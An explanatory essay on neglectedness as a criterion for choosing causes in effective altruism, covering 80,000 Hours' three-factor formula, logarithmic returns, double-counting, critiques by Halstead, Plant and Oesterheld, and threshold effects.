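# Neglectedness as a criterion for choosing which problems to work on

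## What the criterion says and how it is calculated

Neglectedness is one of three criteria that effective altruists use to choose which problems to work on. Effective altruism is a philosophy and social movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to do as much good as they can with limited money and time. They call a problem area, such as malaria or factory farming, a cause. They compare causes by scale (how much good it would do to solve the whole problem), tractability (how far extra effort would get) and neglectedness (how few resources the problem now receives). They hold that, other things equal, the next dollar or worker does more good on a problem that few other people are working on.

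The criterion helps to answer where one more dollar, or one more year of somebody's work, would do the most good. This is a different question from which problem is worst, or how much the world should spend on each. At Oxford University, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2016) explained the difference with two gold fields. One holds a little gold that is easy to dig out, and the other holds a lot more that is harder to reach. The first miner should go to the small field and the next ten to the large one, so which field is the priority depends on how many miners there are to place. Similarly, someone can believe that the world should spend far more in total on climate change than on some obscure risk, and still think that a single donation would do more good if it went to the obscure risk.

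### Origins

The framework goes back to 2012, when the charity evaluator GiveWell began looking for a systematic way to choose causes. Its staff suspected that philanthropists gave this choice the least thought, and that it explained most of the variation in how much good they did. The project, first named GiveWell Labs, became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and an independent organisation in 2017, and has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025. Open Philanthropy's *Cause Selection* states the criterion as "All else equal, we prefer causes that receive less attention from others". Attention from other major philanthropists matters most. The page's other two criteria are importance, also called scale, and tractability.

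In this informal version, the criteria can rank one cause above another only when it comes out ahead on all of them. If one problem is larger and the other more neglected, there is no ranking, according to the online glossary Effective Altruism Concepts. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, tried to fix this by turning the criteria into quantities. Robert Wiblin published the first version in April 2016, according to the EA Forum. The important revision came in February 2017, when *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (2017) redefined tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability. It had been a qualitative rating and became the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve, which allowed the three criteria to be combined arithmetically.

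### Three ratios

In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, each criterion is a ratio:

- Scale = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- Tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources
- Neglectedness = proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar (or extra worker)

Multiply them, and the share solved cancels, and so does the proportional increase. What remains is the quantity a donor wants to know:

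scale × tractability × neglectedness = good done ÷ extra dollar

Neglectedness in this formal sense is one divided by current resources. An extra dollar raises a $10 million budget by one part in 10 million, and a $100 million budget by one part in 100 million.

Suppose that solving a problem completely would save 1 million years of healthy life, its funders now spend $10 million on it, and doubling that sum would solve 1 percent of it. The product is 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 1/10,000,000, or a thousandth of a healthy year per dollar, so a healthy year costs $1,000. If the funders were already spending $100 million and the other two figures stayed the same, a healthy year would cost $10,000.

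Cotton-Barratt's talk has the same formula in calculus. Let V be the good done, S the share of the problem solved and R the resources (money or work) already going to it. Then

dV/dR = dV/dS × (R × dS/dR) × 1/R

The middle term, tractability, is the progress that comes from a given proportional rise in effort. Cotton-Barratt calls it an elasticity, and admits that the split into three terms is mathematically trivial, since it only inserts terms that cancel. The split is useful because hardly anyone can estimate the good done per extra dollar on, say, preventing pandemics, but people can roughly estimate each of the three terms. Cotton-Barratt prefers to call the last term "uncrowdedness", because some people call an area neglected when they mean that it ought to get more resources. The opposite, crowdedness, is how many resources a problem already receives.

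In the formula, tractability is the progress made per proportional increase in resources. In ordinary speech, a "tractable" problem is often one where an extra dollar achieves a lot, which depends partly on how much is already being spent. Using that meaning in the formula therefore counts neglectedness twice.

### The next dollar and the average dollar

The preference for neglected causes rests on diminishing returns, where each further unit of resources does less good than the one before. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* uses the common analogy of a fruit tree. Pickers first take the fruit they can reach from the ground, and after that each piece takes more effort. For example, the charity Malaria Consortium sends its treatments first to the regions where malaria is most common and medicine scarcest. As it raises more money, it moves on to regions with less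 malaria, where the same treatment saves fewer lives.

A donor should look at the marginal return, which is the good done by the next dollar, rather than the average return on all the dollars so far. The two can differ greatly. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability*, an introductory essay on the framework, gives the example of an imaginary Foundation to Cure Rare Diseases in Cute Puppies. Its donors believe they are paying for veterinary research, but the foundation is rich and would fund the research anyway, so their money adds only one more professional puppy cuddler.

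A large enough funder lowers a cause's marginal return by spending on it. Emily Oehlsen's *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (2024) describes how a grantmaker might choose between malaria in sub-Saharan Africa and childhood cancer in the United States. A year's preventive malaria medicine costs between $5 and $6.50 per child, so the grantmaker starts with malaria and funds the best opportunities first. The grantmaker turns to cancer only when the next dollar spent on malaria would save no more children than a dollar spent on cancer. No existing foundation is big enough to reach that point. A small donor's spending barely changes the marginal return, so the choice depends on which cause has the higher marginal return today.

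### Why a tenth of the money can mean ten times the return

The advantage of a less crowded cause depends on how quickly returns diminish. 80,000 Hours considers logarithmic returns the most plausible assumption. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt also expects benefits to be roughly logarithmic when nobody knows how hard a problem is. Under logarithmic returns, every doubling of resources achieves the same amount. The share of the problem solved grows as k ln R, where R is the resources spent and k is a constant that measures how tractable the problem is. A doubling adds k ln 2, or about 0.69k, whether it takes the budget from $10 million to $20 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion.

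The marginal return is the slope of that curve, and the slope of k ln R is k/R. Suppose two causes have the same scale and the same k, but one has $10 million in funding and the other has $100 million. Their slopes are k/10,000,000 and k/100,000,000, so the next dollar achieves ten times as much in the less funded cause. Doubling the funding produces the same progress in each cause, but it costs ten times as much in the better funded one.

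With a different curve the advantage shrinks or vanishes:

| How the share solved grows with resources R | Marginal return | Advantage of a cause with a tenth of the funding | Advantage with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic: k ln R | k/R | 10 times | 100 times |
| Square root: k√R | k/(2√R) | about 3.2 times | 10 times |
| Linear: kR | k | none | none |

The three-ratio formula is an identity, so it holds for every row of the table. A cause with a tenth of the funding always has ten times the neglectedness, in the formal sense, but tractability depends on the returns curve. On the square-root curve, doubling a large budget solves about 3.2 times as much of the problem as doubling one a tenth the size, which offsets part of the tenfold advantage. On the linear curve, the difference in tractability offsets all of it. Tractability is independent of existing funding only under logarithmic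 returns, so only then can someone calculate the advantage from the budgets alone.

Real budgets differ enough for this to matter a great deal. Oehlsen cites estimates that lead poisoning killed about 900,000 people in 2019 and HIV/AIDS about 864,000. Philanthropists and aid agencies spend $10–15 million a year on lead and around $10 billion on HIV, roughly 670 to 1,000 times as much. If the two problems were otherwise alike, the next dollar for lead would do 670 to 1,000 times as much good as one for HIV under logarithmic returns, 26 to 32 times as much under square-root returns, and the same amount under linear returns.

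The logarithm can only be an approximation for the middle of the range, because k ln R falls to minus infinity as the budget approaches zero and eventually passes 100 percent of the problem as the budget grows. 80,000 Hours says returns might diminish slightly more slowly than this, or faster, which would make the advantage larger than tenfold. It also says returns might increase, with each further unit doing more good than the one before, mostly inside organisations or in fields with fewer than 100 people.

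### Scoring a cause

Because the three factors range over many powers of ten, 80,000 Hours puts them on a logarithmic scale, on which every two points stand for a factor of ten. Multiplying the factors then becomes adding the scores. For neglectedness the scale runs as follows:

| Direct spending per year | Full-time staff | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 or less | 1 or fewer | 12 |
| $1 million | 10 | 10 |
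| $10 million | 100 | 8 |
| $100 million | 1,000 | 6 |
| $1 billion | 10,000 | 4 |
| $10 billion | 100,000 | 2 |
| $100 billion | 1 million | 0 |

If money and staff give different neglectedness scores, 80,000 Hours uses the lower one. Scores above 10 are rare because 80,000 Hours assumes that even an obscure problem attracts at least $1 million unless a thorough search has shown otherwise. For tractability, a problem scores 8 if doubling the effort would solve all of it, 6 if it would solve 10 percent, 4 if it would solve 1 percent, and so on down to 0.

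"Direct" in the table means that 80,000 Hours counts only the effort of people who are trying to solve the problem, and leaves out people whose work helps by accident. For instance, few institutes work on the causes of ageing as such, but biomedical researchers in general spend vastly more and have probably produced most of the progress on ageing. An earlier version of the framework tried to count this indirect effort too, but that proved impractical. Leaving it out does no harm as long as the tractability score accounts for it. If people in neighbouring fields have already tried the promising ideas, doubling the small direct effort will solve less of the problem, so tractability should be lower. However, 80,000 Hours finds tractability the hardest factor to estimate, and someone who looks up a small direct budget and then guesses at tractability without considering neighbouring fields will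 overrate the cause.

Several years ago, 80,000 Hours published figures for two causes that show how the method works. A reply to OmariZi on the EA Forum repeats these figures.

| | Catastrophe caused by AI | Factory farming |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 16 (a risk of about 10% within 100 years) | 10 to 12 (ending it would raise the expected value of the future by 0.01–0.1%) |
| Neglectedness | 6 (about $100 million a year) | 6 to 8 ($10–100 million a year) |
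| Tractability | 4 (doubling the effort would cut the risk by about 1%) | 4 (no figure, but a similar rating) |
| Sum | 26 | 20 to 24 |

On 80,000 Hours' conversion, the sum of 26 means that one extra worker lowers the risk of existential catastrophe by about one in a million. Calculating the effect directly gives the same answer. A hundredth of a 10 percent risk is 0.1 percent, and dividing that among the 1,000 workers who correspond to a $100 million budget gives one in a million per worker.

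AI scores 2 to 6 points higher than factory farming, entirely because of scale. On these figures, factory farming is at least as neglected as AI and may be ten times more neglected. Funding for work on factory farming has since grown. 80,000 Hours' *Factory farming* reports about $400 million and 3,000 people going toward the problem, which gives it a neglectedness score of just under 5.

80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking only when two causes' scores differ by 4 points or more, and it treats a gap of 3 or fewer as a close call. Four points represent a factor of 100. A cause with a tenth of another's funding, and equal to it in everything else, scores only 2 points higher, which is within the margin of error. Neglectedness can therefore settle a comparison by itself only when budgets differ about a hundredfold. Some budgets do differ that much. 80,000 Hours estimates that work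 to prevent engineered pandemics gets $1–2 billion a year, a five-hundredth of what climate change gets, which gives it a neglectedness advantage of more than 5 points.

### What its defenders concede

Nobody who uses the framework thinks that neglect is enough. Cotton-Barratt remarks that almost no one is building perpetual motion machines, and that success would be wonderful, but physics rules them out. Rescuing one bee isn't worth an hour either, however easy it is and however few others volunteer. The people who first wrote down the criterion now give it less weight than simple multiplication would suggest. According to Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*, scale now carries significantly more weight than it did a decade ago, and a cause need not be neglected if it is big enough and a knowledgeable funder can find gaps in it. Coefficient Giving still thinks that the first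 dollars into a truly neglected field can go especially far. In 2024 it launched a fund against lead exposure that spent $42 million in its first year, more than three times what philanthropists had been spending annually. On 80,000 Hours' scale, tripling the money in a cause lowers its score by only about one point.

The result also depends on where someone draws the boundary of a problem. Malaria looks more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an unusually promising part of it, and someone could promote a favourite cause by defining it narrowly. 80,000 Hours warns about this and insists on using the same boundary for scale and neglectedness. A small budget for one disease does not show whether global health in general should be a priority.

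80,000 Hours no longer puts numerical scores on its list of problems. Replying to *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, its website director said the scores had not really been driving the staff's views and looked more precise than they were. The director said the three criteria still shape those views substantially, but as part of a judgement that also draws on surveys of advisers.

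Finally, in 80,000 Hours' framework, neglectedness is a good sign only if others neglect the problem for bad reasons, such as not caring about the people or animals it harms. Ageing partly fails this test, since one reason for its small budget is that many scientists think it is very hard to solve. If all donors already gave wherever the next dollar would do the most good, as Oehlsen's grantmaker does, small causes would be small because they had run out of good opportunities sooner, so a low budget would be no reason to give.

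## Does neglectedness add anything to tractability?

Because the return on an extra dollar depends partly on existing spending, people can easily count neglectedness a second time as tractability.

### The double-counting error

Suppose two problems are equally large, and each doubling of resources solves 1 percent of either problem. Funders spend $10 million a year on one and $1 billion on the other. A donor has an extra $1 million to give.

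| | Smaller budget | Larger budget | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current spending | $10 million | $1 billion | 1 to 100 |
| Share solved by the extra $1 million | 0.14% | 0.0014% | about 100 to 1 |
| Share solved by doubling the budget | 1% | 1% | 1 to 1 |

The donation does roughly 100 times as much good in the cause with the smaller budget. If the donor calls this gap "tractability", because money does more good there, and then multiplies it by the hundredfold difference in neglectedness, the donor gets an advantage of 10,000 times. This double counting would make the less funded cause look better than one with 1,000 times its scale.

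80,000 Hours admits that the informal version of its framework can lead to double counting. Defining tractability per doubling avoids this, because both causes then have the same tractability, 1 percent, and the hundredfold difference appears only under neglectedness. Spreading the 1 percent evenly over $10 million is an approximation. It gives 0.1 percent per million instead of 0.14, because the first dollars of a doubling achieve more than the last. Under logarithmic returns the error is the same proportion for every budget, so it doesn't affect comparisons.

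Looser versions of the framework lack this protection. Michael Dickens points out in *Evaluation Frameworks* (2016) that the three criteria matter only as proxies for marginal impact, which doesn't justify scoring a cause on each one and adding up the scores. Adding makes sense in 80,000 Hours' later version only because its scores are logarithmic.

### Halstead's dilemma

John Halstead, then a researcher at Founders Pledge, argued that neglectedness is unnecessary on either definition of tractability. If tractability is the share of a problem solved per extra dollar, then scale times tractability already gives the good done per dollar. If it is the share solved per doubling of resources, the calculation does need neglectedness, but anyone who can fill in all three terms already has an estimate of cost-effectiveness, and the framework was supposed to help people who don't have one. *Complications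 in evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld, 2017) also notes that idealised definitions make the product of the factors equal to expected value, but that the factors then stop being a heuristic. Oesterheld doubts that people usually apply the idealised definitions.

Halstead prefers to estimate cost-effectiveness directly wherever possible. Britain's National Health Service was willing to pay up to £20,000, then about $25,000, for one year of healthy life. GiveWell estimated at the time that distributing bednets against malaria saved a child's life for about $7,500. The same amount would buy about four months of healthy life in Britain. These figures are enough to choose between the two without knowing total health spending, even if neglect explains why lives are so much cheaper to save in poor countries.

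Halstead's other example comes from the development economist Lant Pritchett, who estimated that employing all the world's economists for 50 years would cost about $300 billion. Pritchett also estimated that China's change of economic strategy had produced $14 trillion in extra output. If the economists' work raised the probability of that change by only 4 percentage points, the expected gain was $560 billion, or nearly $1.90 per dollar spent. A well-regarded programme of direct help for poor households returned about $1.70 per dollar. This calculation doesn't require an estimate of how neglected economics is either.

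When no direct estimate is possible, Halstead would define tractability per dollar and treat neglectedness as one of the things that determine it, along with political opposition, the incentives to solve the problem and the amount of coordination required. On a graph of good done against resources, scale is the greatest height the curve reaches and neglectedness is the cause's present position along the horizontal axis. The other factors determine the curve's shape. A donor would proceed as follows:

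1. Rank the causes by scale divided by current spending.
2. Compare the other factors as if every cause had the same funding.
3. Judge whether those factors differ enough to overturn the ranking.

For example, nuclear power is much more neglected than renewable energy as a response to climate change, but it is arguably also less popular at every level of funding.

This procedure is similar to 80,000 Hours' formula. Scale divided by current spending is scale times neglectedness, so the initial ranking matches the formula's if every cause has the same tractability per doubling. If returns are logarithmic, comparing causes as if they had equal funding is the same as comparing their tractability per doubling. The main difference is that Halstead doesn't turn the final judgement into a number and accepts that many pairs of causes will have no clear ranking.

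The usual reply to the dilemma is that the separate terms are easier to estimate, which was Cotton-Barratt's reason for splitting the formula. A researcher who couldn't say what share of a problem another $100 would solve might still have a view on what twice as many colleagues would achieve. Halstead answered that both guesses require some idea of what the whole solution would cost. That is true, and anyone who knows the budget can convert one guess into the other. But people have better intuitions about a figure like 2 percent than about one with seven zeros after the decimal point, and they can often look up the budget.

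80,000 Hours recommends direct estimates where good data exist, as in much of health. It uses the three factors mainly for political advocacy, original research and fields where nobody has found an intervention that works. The reply seems right for those purposes. Neglectedness helps people who have no good estimate of what the next dollar would do, but it adds nothing when they have one.

### Terms that cancel and causes with no money

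Some critics object that the proportional increase in resources is in the formula only to cancel, and that any other quantity would cancel just as well. Someone could multiply good done per dragon in *Game of Thrones* by dragons per dollar. The algebra is valid, but nobody can estimate good done per dragon. A driver who multiplies litres per kilometre by the price of a litre also uses a quantity that cancels, but gets a useful answer because both ratios are easy to find. Whether the proportional increase is as useful depends on how well people can estimate the ratios that contain it.

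The formula breaks down for a cause that has no resources. The first dollar is then an infinite proportional increase, so neglectedness is infinite, tractability is zero and their product is undefined. More generally, the formula is reliable only for contributions that are small compared with the existing budget. Economists' price elasticities have the same defect at zero and are still useful elsewhere. For an untouched problem, a donor can estimate the share solved per dollar instead. 80,000 Hours assumes that every problem already gets at least $1 million, which also prevents division by zero but makes the result depend on the minimum chosen. A minimum of $100,000 would make the same cause look ten times more neglected.

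### Redrawing the boundary

Michael Plant read Halstead and then posted a doctoral thesis chapter, *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation*, which combines the zero-budget problem with the fact that people can draw the boundaries of a cause wherever they like. Suppose that helping any poor person is equally cost-effective. Poverty as a whole receives a lot of money, but one poor person, P, receives none. If helping P counts as its own cause, "cause P", then that cause is completely neglected and its ratio of scale to resources is infinite, even though helping P is by assumption no more cost-effective than helping any other poor person.

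Halstead replied that this is an extreme case, and that comparing malaria with diabetes, for instance, still makes sense. But the same problem arises when every budget is above zero. Suppose helping any one of 1 million poor people costs $1,000, and donors spend $100 million a year. One district has 10,000 of these people and gets $100,000. Scale divided by spending makes the district look ten times better than the country as a whole. Doubling the national budget would help another 100,000 people, or 10 percent of the country's poor, while doubling the district's would help 100 more, or 1 percent of the district's poor. The district is ten times more neglected relative to its size and ten times less tractable, so a dollar does the same good in both.

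A donor therefore gets the right answer if they estimate tractability separately for each boundary, but not if they rank causes by scale and spending alone or assume that all causes are about equally tractable.

### How much can tractability vary?

Some argue that it is usually safe to assume problems are roughly equally tractable. Their baseline is a problem that would be 10 percent solved, or would have a 10 percent chance of being solved, if resources doubled. Under logarithmic returns, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same result. Few solvable problems are that hard. For example, with 1,000 times the resources, humanity would probably have much better than a 10 percent chance of starting a colony on Mars. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would be completely solved by one doubling, but such problems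 are rare among those that are large and neglected. Most problems worth considering should therefore lie within a hundredfold range of tractability.

80,000 Hours' scoring table allows tractability to vary by a factor of 10,000, but the examples 80,000 Hours gave when it introduced the definition fit the narrower range. In those examples, doubling the resources might cut the damage from an easy problem by 10 to 100 percent, but solve only an additional 1 percent of a slow one. If the narrower range is right, most of the differences between causes come from scale and neglectedness. Someone who concedes that cause A is 300 times larger than cause B would then need strong evidence to suggest that B might be 100 times more tractable.

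The argument depends on the shape of the returns curve. Clearing a heap of rubbish costs about the same per load throughout, so the share cleared by doubling the spending depends on how much has already been spent. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, doubling vaccine funding from $1 million to $2 million would have done almost nothing to supply billions of people, but doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made an appreciable difference.

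The argument also requires that somebody knows how to start. Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, said his colleagues never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because they had no way to attack those problems. More money would not have changed that. In other fields, such as wild animal welfare, the effects of intervening are so hard to trace that extra work might do harm, which a range of positive numbers doesn't allow for.

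Problems may also look similar partly because of how people describe them. Fewer than 10 percent of the world's people are undernourished, but people don't call undernourishment 90 percent solved. They usually define a problem as the part that remains, which makes the share that the next doubling would solve look larger.

Assuming a hundredfold range for tractability can cause the largest errors when a cause is broad. Supporters of a project to vaccinate 100 people could redefine the cause to include another 100,000 people in a war zone whom nobody can reach. Scale would rise about a thousandfold, and spending would stay the same. Tractability would fall a thousandfold, because the money would still vaccinate the same 100 people. But someone who believes that tractability can't vary by more than a factor of 100 would lower it by only that much, and conclude that the project had become ten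 times better. The rule of thumb is reasonable for fairly narrow problems with a known approach. Applied to something like "the best use of resources in space", it would hide the main uncertainty, which is whether anyone alive today can affect the outcome.

### What a small budget signals

Even a correct calculation takes the budget as given, though the reasons for its size may be evidence about the cause. Oesterheld distinguishes three things people mean by neglectedness: that extra resources would pay for more promising work, that a donor cares about the cause much more than society does, or that few people or dollars are going to it. Only the first matters in itself. The other two are proxies for it, and the size of the budget is the easiest to measure. It is hard to infer from a budget how much promising work remains, because returns curves differ in scale as well as shape. $10 million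 might exhaust the good opportunities in a small field but use up few of those in a large one. Future spending matters too. 80,000 Hours has no general method for problems that will attract much more effort later, but suggests considering whether spending is rising or falling as well as its present level.

If all other funders shared the donor's values, knew everything relevant and put their money wherever the next dollar did the most good, a cause's low budget would be no reason to give to it. The next dollar would do equal good in every cause they supported. They would leave out only causes where even the first dollar would do less good than that, so complete neglect would be a bad sign.

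Real funders know less than this, but they may still know something the donor doesn't. Under logarithmic returns, write the marginal return of a cause as

(p + u)/R

where R is its current resources, p is the donor's estimate of scale times tractability, and u is the error in that estimate, which the donor can't see. Take two causes with the same p, one of which has a tenth of the other's budget.

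- If other funders' choices have nothing to do with u, the budgets carry no information about it. The less funded cause has ten times the expected marginal return.
- If other funders know u and share the donor's values, they give in proportion to p + u. The less funded cause has a tenth of the budget because it has a tenth of the promise, and the advantage disappears.
- If the donor thinks these two explanations are equally likely, the expected advantage is the average of 10 and 1, or 5.5.

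Controlling for scale and tractability doesn't remove the problem, since the donor can control only for p. Correcting for it in 80,000 Hours' formula would mean giving neglected causes lower tractability on average. But the tractability scores 80,000 Hours used to publish were nearly the same for every problem, so a small budget led almost directly to a higher total score.

The size of the correction depends on who the other funders are. It should be large for a donor choosing among GiveWell's recommended charities, whose supporters have similar aims and read the same research. It should be smaller in most of philanthropy, where a project may be short of money because nobody has assessed it. A low share price, by comparison, usually reflects the judgement of many analysts. Several years ago, one critic of the neglectedness criterion checked a list of 76 British animal charities and found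 only four that seemed to focus on factory farming, which is hard to reconcile with funders equalising marginal returns.

### Caring more than others do

A donor can avoid some of this guesswork by looking for problems that are neglected because other people care less about the outcome. Paul Christiano's argument for doing so appears in 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014). If a donor cares about something K times more than society does, then, other things equal, spending on it should do about K times as much good by the donor's own values as spending on other things.

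The argument assumes that society has balanced marginal returns across problems, which is also why a small budget is uninformative. Suppose $1,000 will pay for either one cataract operation or better lives for 500 hens, and society values the two equally. A donor who cares ten times as much about hens would value better lives for 50 hens as much as the operation, so by that donor's standards, $1,000 achieves ten times as much when spent on hens. This doesn't depend on how much anyone already spends on hens, but it does require other funders to pursue their own values competently and to have different values from the donor's. 80,000 Hours applies the argument to future generations, whose interests it thinks society greatly undervalues.

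Measuring K is harder. 80,000 Hours suggests observing the trade-offs people make, or adding up estimates of the parts. For example, to estimate how much society cares about preventing a disaster that would kill 1,000 people and destroy $1 billion of property, one could add what it pays elsewhere to save that many lives and to protect that much property. These estimates are rough, and 80,000 Hours was unsure how much weight the whole consideration deserved.

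The relevant comparison is also with the marginal funder, the person who cares least about a cause but still thinks it worth some money, not the average member of the public. If everyone who funds hen welfare already cares about hens as much as the donor does, K is 1 and the donor should expect ordinary returns, even if the rest of society cares little and the total budget is small.

Finally, the argument covers only opportunities that society is almost willing to take. There are many of these if returns diminish steadily and every reasonable cause gets some money. The argument doesn't cover causes that nobody else has seriously considered, which are the most neglected of all and may be arbitrarily bad. Such causes can still be excellent if whatever discourages other people is almost no burden to the donor.

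## Do returns fall as a cause fills up?

The claim that extra money does ten times as much good in an otherwise similar cause with a tenth of the funding assumes logarithmic returns. A theoretical argument supports that assumption, as does some evidence from research and global health.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt starts with a single problem that people will solve completely once total spending reaches some threshold D, with nothing to show for their money before then. Building an economical fusion reactor might be like this, and so might changing a law by lobbying. Nobody knows D, even to the nearest power of ten. Suppose it lies between x and y, and is as likely to fall within one doubling of spending as within any other in that range. The chance of success by the time spending reaches z is then

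ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

If x is $1 million and y is $1 billion, every doubling of spending adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success. Expected returns are therefore logarithmic, even though the actual returns are all or nothing.

A donor who arrives later also knows that the money spent so far hasn't solved the problem, which rules out the lower values of D. The chance that one more dollar will solve it is now about

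1 ÷ (z × ln(y/z))

This chance falls as spending grows, but it starts to rise again once spending passes about 37 percent of the upper limit y, because so few possible values of D remain. With a limit of $1 billion, the chances are:

| Spent so far without success | Chance that another $1 million solves the problem |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 2.1% |
| $100 million | 0.43% |
| $370 million | 0.27% |
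| $900 million | 1.1% |

A donor who is sure that $1 billion would be enough should therefore prefer a problem that has already absorbed $900 million to one that has absorbed $100 million, other things equal. This preference doesn't follow if the donor has no upper limit in mind. For that case, Cotton-Barratt suggests a long-tailed distribution in which the chance of success per dollar is α/z, where α is a constant, so the chance keeps falling as spending grows.

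Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* extends the argument to causes that contain many problems, as most do. A field might have ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, all equally valuable. People who start with the easiest would solve the first ten for $10 million, the next ten for another $100 million and the last ten for another $1 billion. Each tenfold increase in total spending therefore adds about the same value.

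Returns are still roughly logarithmic if people work on every problem at once instead of choosing well, though they diminish a little more slowly. Cotton-Barratt tested this in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 percent harder than the last. If returns were exactly logarithmic, doubling total effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units would have halved the marginal return. It fell by a factor of only 1.4, or 1.9 with 200 problems.

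The argument requires that harder problems aren't systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. If the $10 million problems were each worth ten times as much as the $1 million ones, and the $100 million problems 100 times as much, a dollar would do the same good on any of them. Cotton-Barratt also warns that the approximation can break down at the beginning and end of a field.

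### Evidence from research and health

The best-known evidence comes from economists who study innovation. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with results across a range of industries, products and firms. For about half a century, engineers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Everywhere the economists looked, they found that the same amount of progress took more and more research effort.

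Critics object that this measures percentage growth. Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, illustrates the dispute with American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant while yields rose at a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre a year, from about 100 to 150. Annual growth slowed from 1.5 to 1 percent, but the same research effort kept producing the same amount of extra corn. The two measures differ far more for chips. If doubling the number of transistors on a chip now adds a million times as many as it did in the early 1970s and takes 18 times as many researchers, each researcher adds about 55,000 times as many.

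A donor usually cares about absolute amounts, such as lives saved or tonnes of food, so the corn figures are weak evidence for the diminishing returns that matter here. The health figures are stronger, because Bloom and colleagues counted years of life saved and found that each clinical trial or research article contributed fewer over time. In another essay for the OECD, Scannell reports that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. It has risen modestly since, partly because companies have turned to drugs for rare diseases, which have fewer eligible patients.

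However, dividing all new drugs by all research spending gives the average return, and a donor needs to know the marginal one. Economists who estimated how the drug industry had responded to demand since the late 1980s found that its fixed costs had risen, but found no decline in the marginal productivity of its investments. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) tracked 45 years of patenting by American firms and found that patents per unit of research input rose on average, while firms' growth, after controlling for growth in their patents, declined. All these comparisons are over time, and other things besides spending have changed. Clancy mentions an ageing scientific workforce and companies' retreat from basic science as other possible reasons for falling productivity.

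Global health offers a more direct example. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that expanding childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s would have saved a life for about $300 in today's money. The cheapest programmes now, such as antimalarial medicines, cost around $3,000 per life saved. Individual donors have no obvious opportunities left in childhood vaccination, because large funders such as the vaccine alliance Gavi have already funded them. This supports the idea that donors use up the best opportunities first. To work out how steeply returns fall as spending grows, we would also need to know how much total spending rose while the cost per life saved went up tenfold.

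The period over which to count spending also depends on the work. Malaria nets last about two years, so 80,000 Hours compares spending within a two-year period. A vaccine needs to be invented only once, so all past spending on the research counts. Two causes with the same annual budget can therefore be at very different points on their returns curves.

### Thresholds and lumpy benefits

Some projects achieve almost nothing until enough people join in. The philosopher Antonin Broi, in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, imagines two donors, Alice and Bob. Each can fund an easy project with quick benefits or contribute to changing an institution, which takes both of them. The good they do in total is:

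| | Bob funds systemic change | Bob funds the easy project |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice funds systemic change** | 2 | 0.6 |
| **Alice funds the easy project** | 0.6 | 1 |

The easy project has diminishing returns, because the first donor achieves 0.6 and the second adds only 0.4. Systemic change has increasing returns, because the first contribution achieves nothing and the second achieves 2. If both donors are funding the easy project, one switching alone would reduce the total from 1 to 0.6, but both switching together would raise it to 2. Broi argues that effective altruists might never consider switching together. They tend to fund the best opportunity until its marginal return falls to that of the next best, then move on to that one, without asking what they could achieve by pooling or saving their money.

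Broi doesn't claim that any particular project has this structure, and concedes that the argument weakens when nobody knows where the threshold is. A law either passes or fails, so some contribution will be decisive, but donors can only estimate the chance that it will be theirs. If that chance falls as a campaign grows, expected returns diminish even though actual returns come all at once. The philosopher Alexander Dietz had suggested that effective altruists could have changed the result of the 2016 American presidential election by all funding Hillary Clinton. Broi replies that the campaign already had so much money that each donor should have expected to have a small effect, and the whole group an effect at most roughly proportional to its size.

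This smoothing, which Cotton-Barratt's model also uses, works only when the threshold could be almost anywhere. If a bill needs 51 votes, an advocate who has 45 gains much more from the next vote than one who has 5. In such cases donors can also talk to each other. Clark and Pummer point out in *Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism* that better coordination solves this kind of dilemma, because once everyone else is doing their part of the best joint plan, each person does the most good by joining in.

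Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, make a related objection to judging a charity by what its last dollar achieved. In their example, a farmer's field contains heavy rocks that each take two people to lift, so one worker alone lifts nothing. If the farmer inferred that the next worker would also achieve nothing, she would never hire anyone.

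Oppressive customs can work in the same way. A Chinese family that gave up footbinding while others continued might have made its daughter unmarriageable, though everyone would have been better off if all families had stopped. The practice lasted for a thousand years and then ended within a generation, once a large enough minority had abandoned it. The first families to stop probably lost by it, while the family that made the minority large enough triggered nearly all the benefit. A charity working against such a custom could therefore look ineffective until just before it succeeded.

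Côté and Steuwer's solution in principle is the Shapley value, which credits each participant with the average of what they would add over every order in which the group could form. A lifter adds nothing if she arrives first and one lifted lump if she arrives second, so each of the two gets credit for half a lump. Calculating this requires knowing what every possible group would achieve, but campaigners rarely know how many people must abandon a custom before it collapses. Footbinding existed only in China, so nobody could have learned the number from an earlier case.

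The Shapley value also measures something slightly different from what a donor needs to know. If three workers turn up to lift a lump that needs two, each has a Shapley value of one third, but any two of them could lift it alone. The Shapley value helps in judging whether a group is worth assembling, but is little help in deciding whether the next person should join it.

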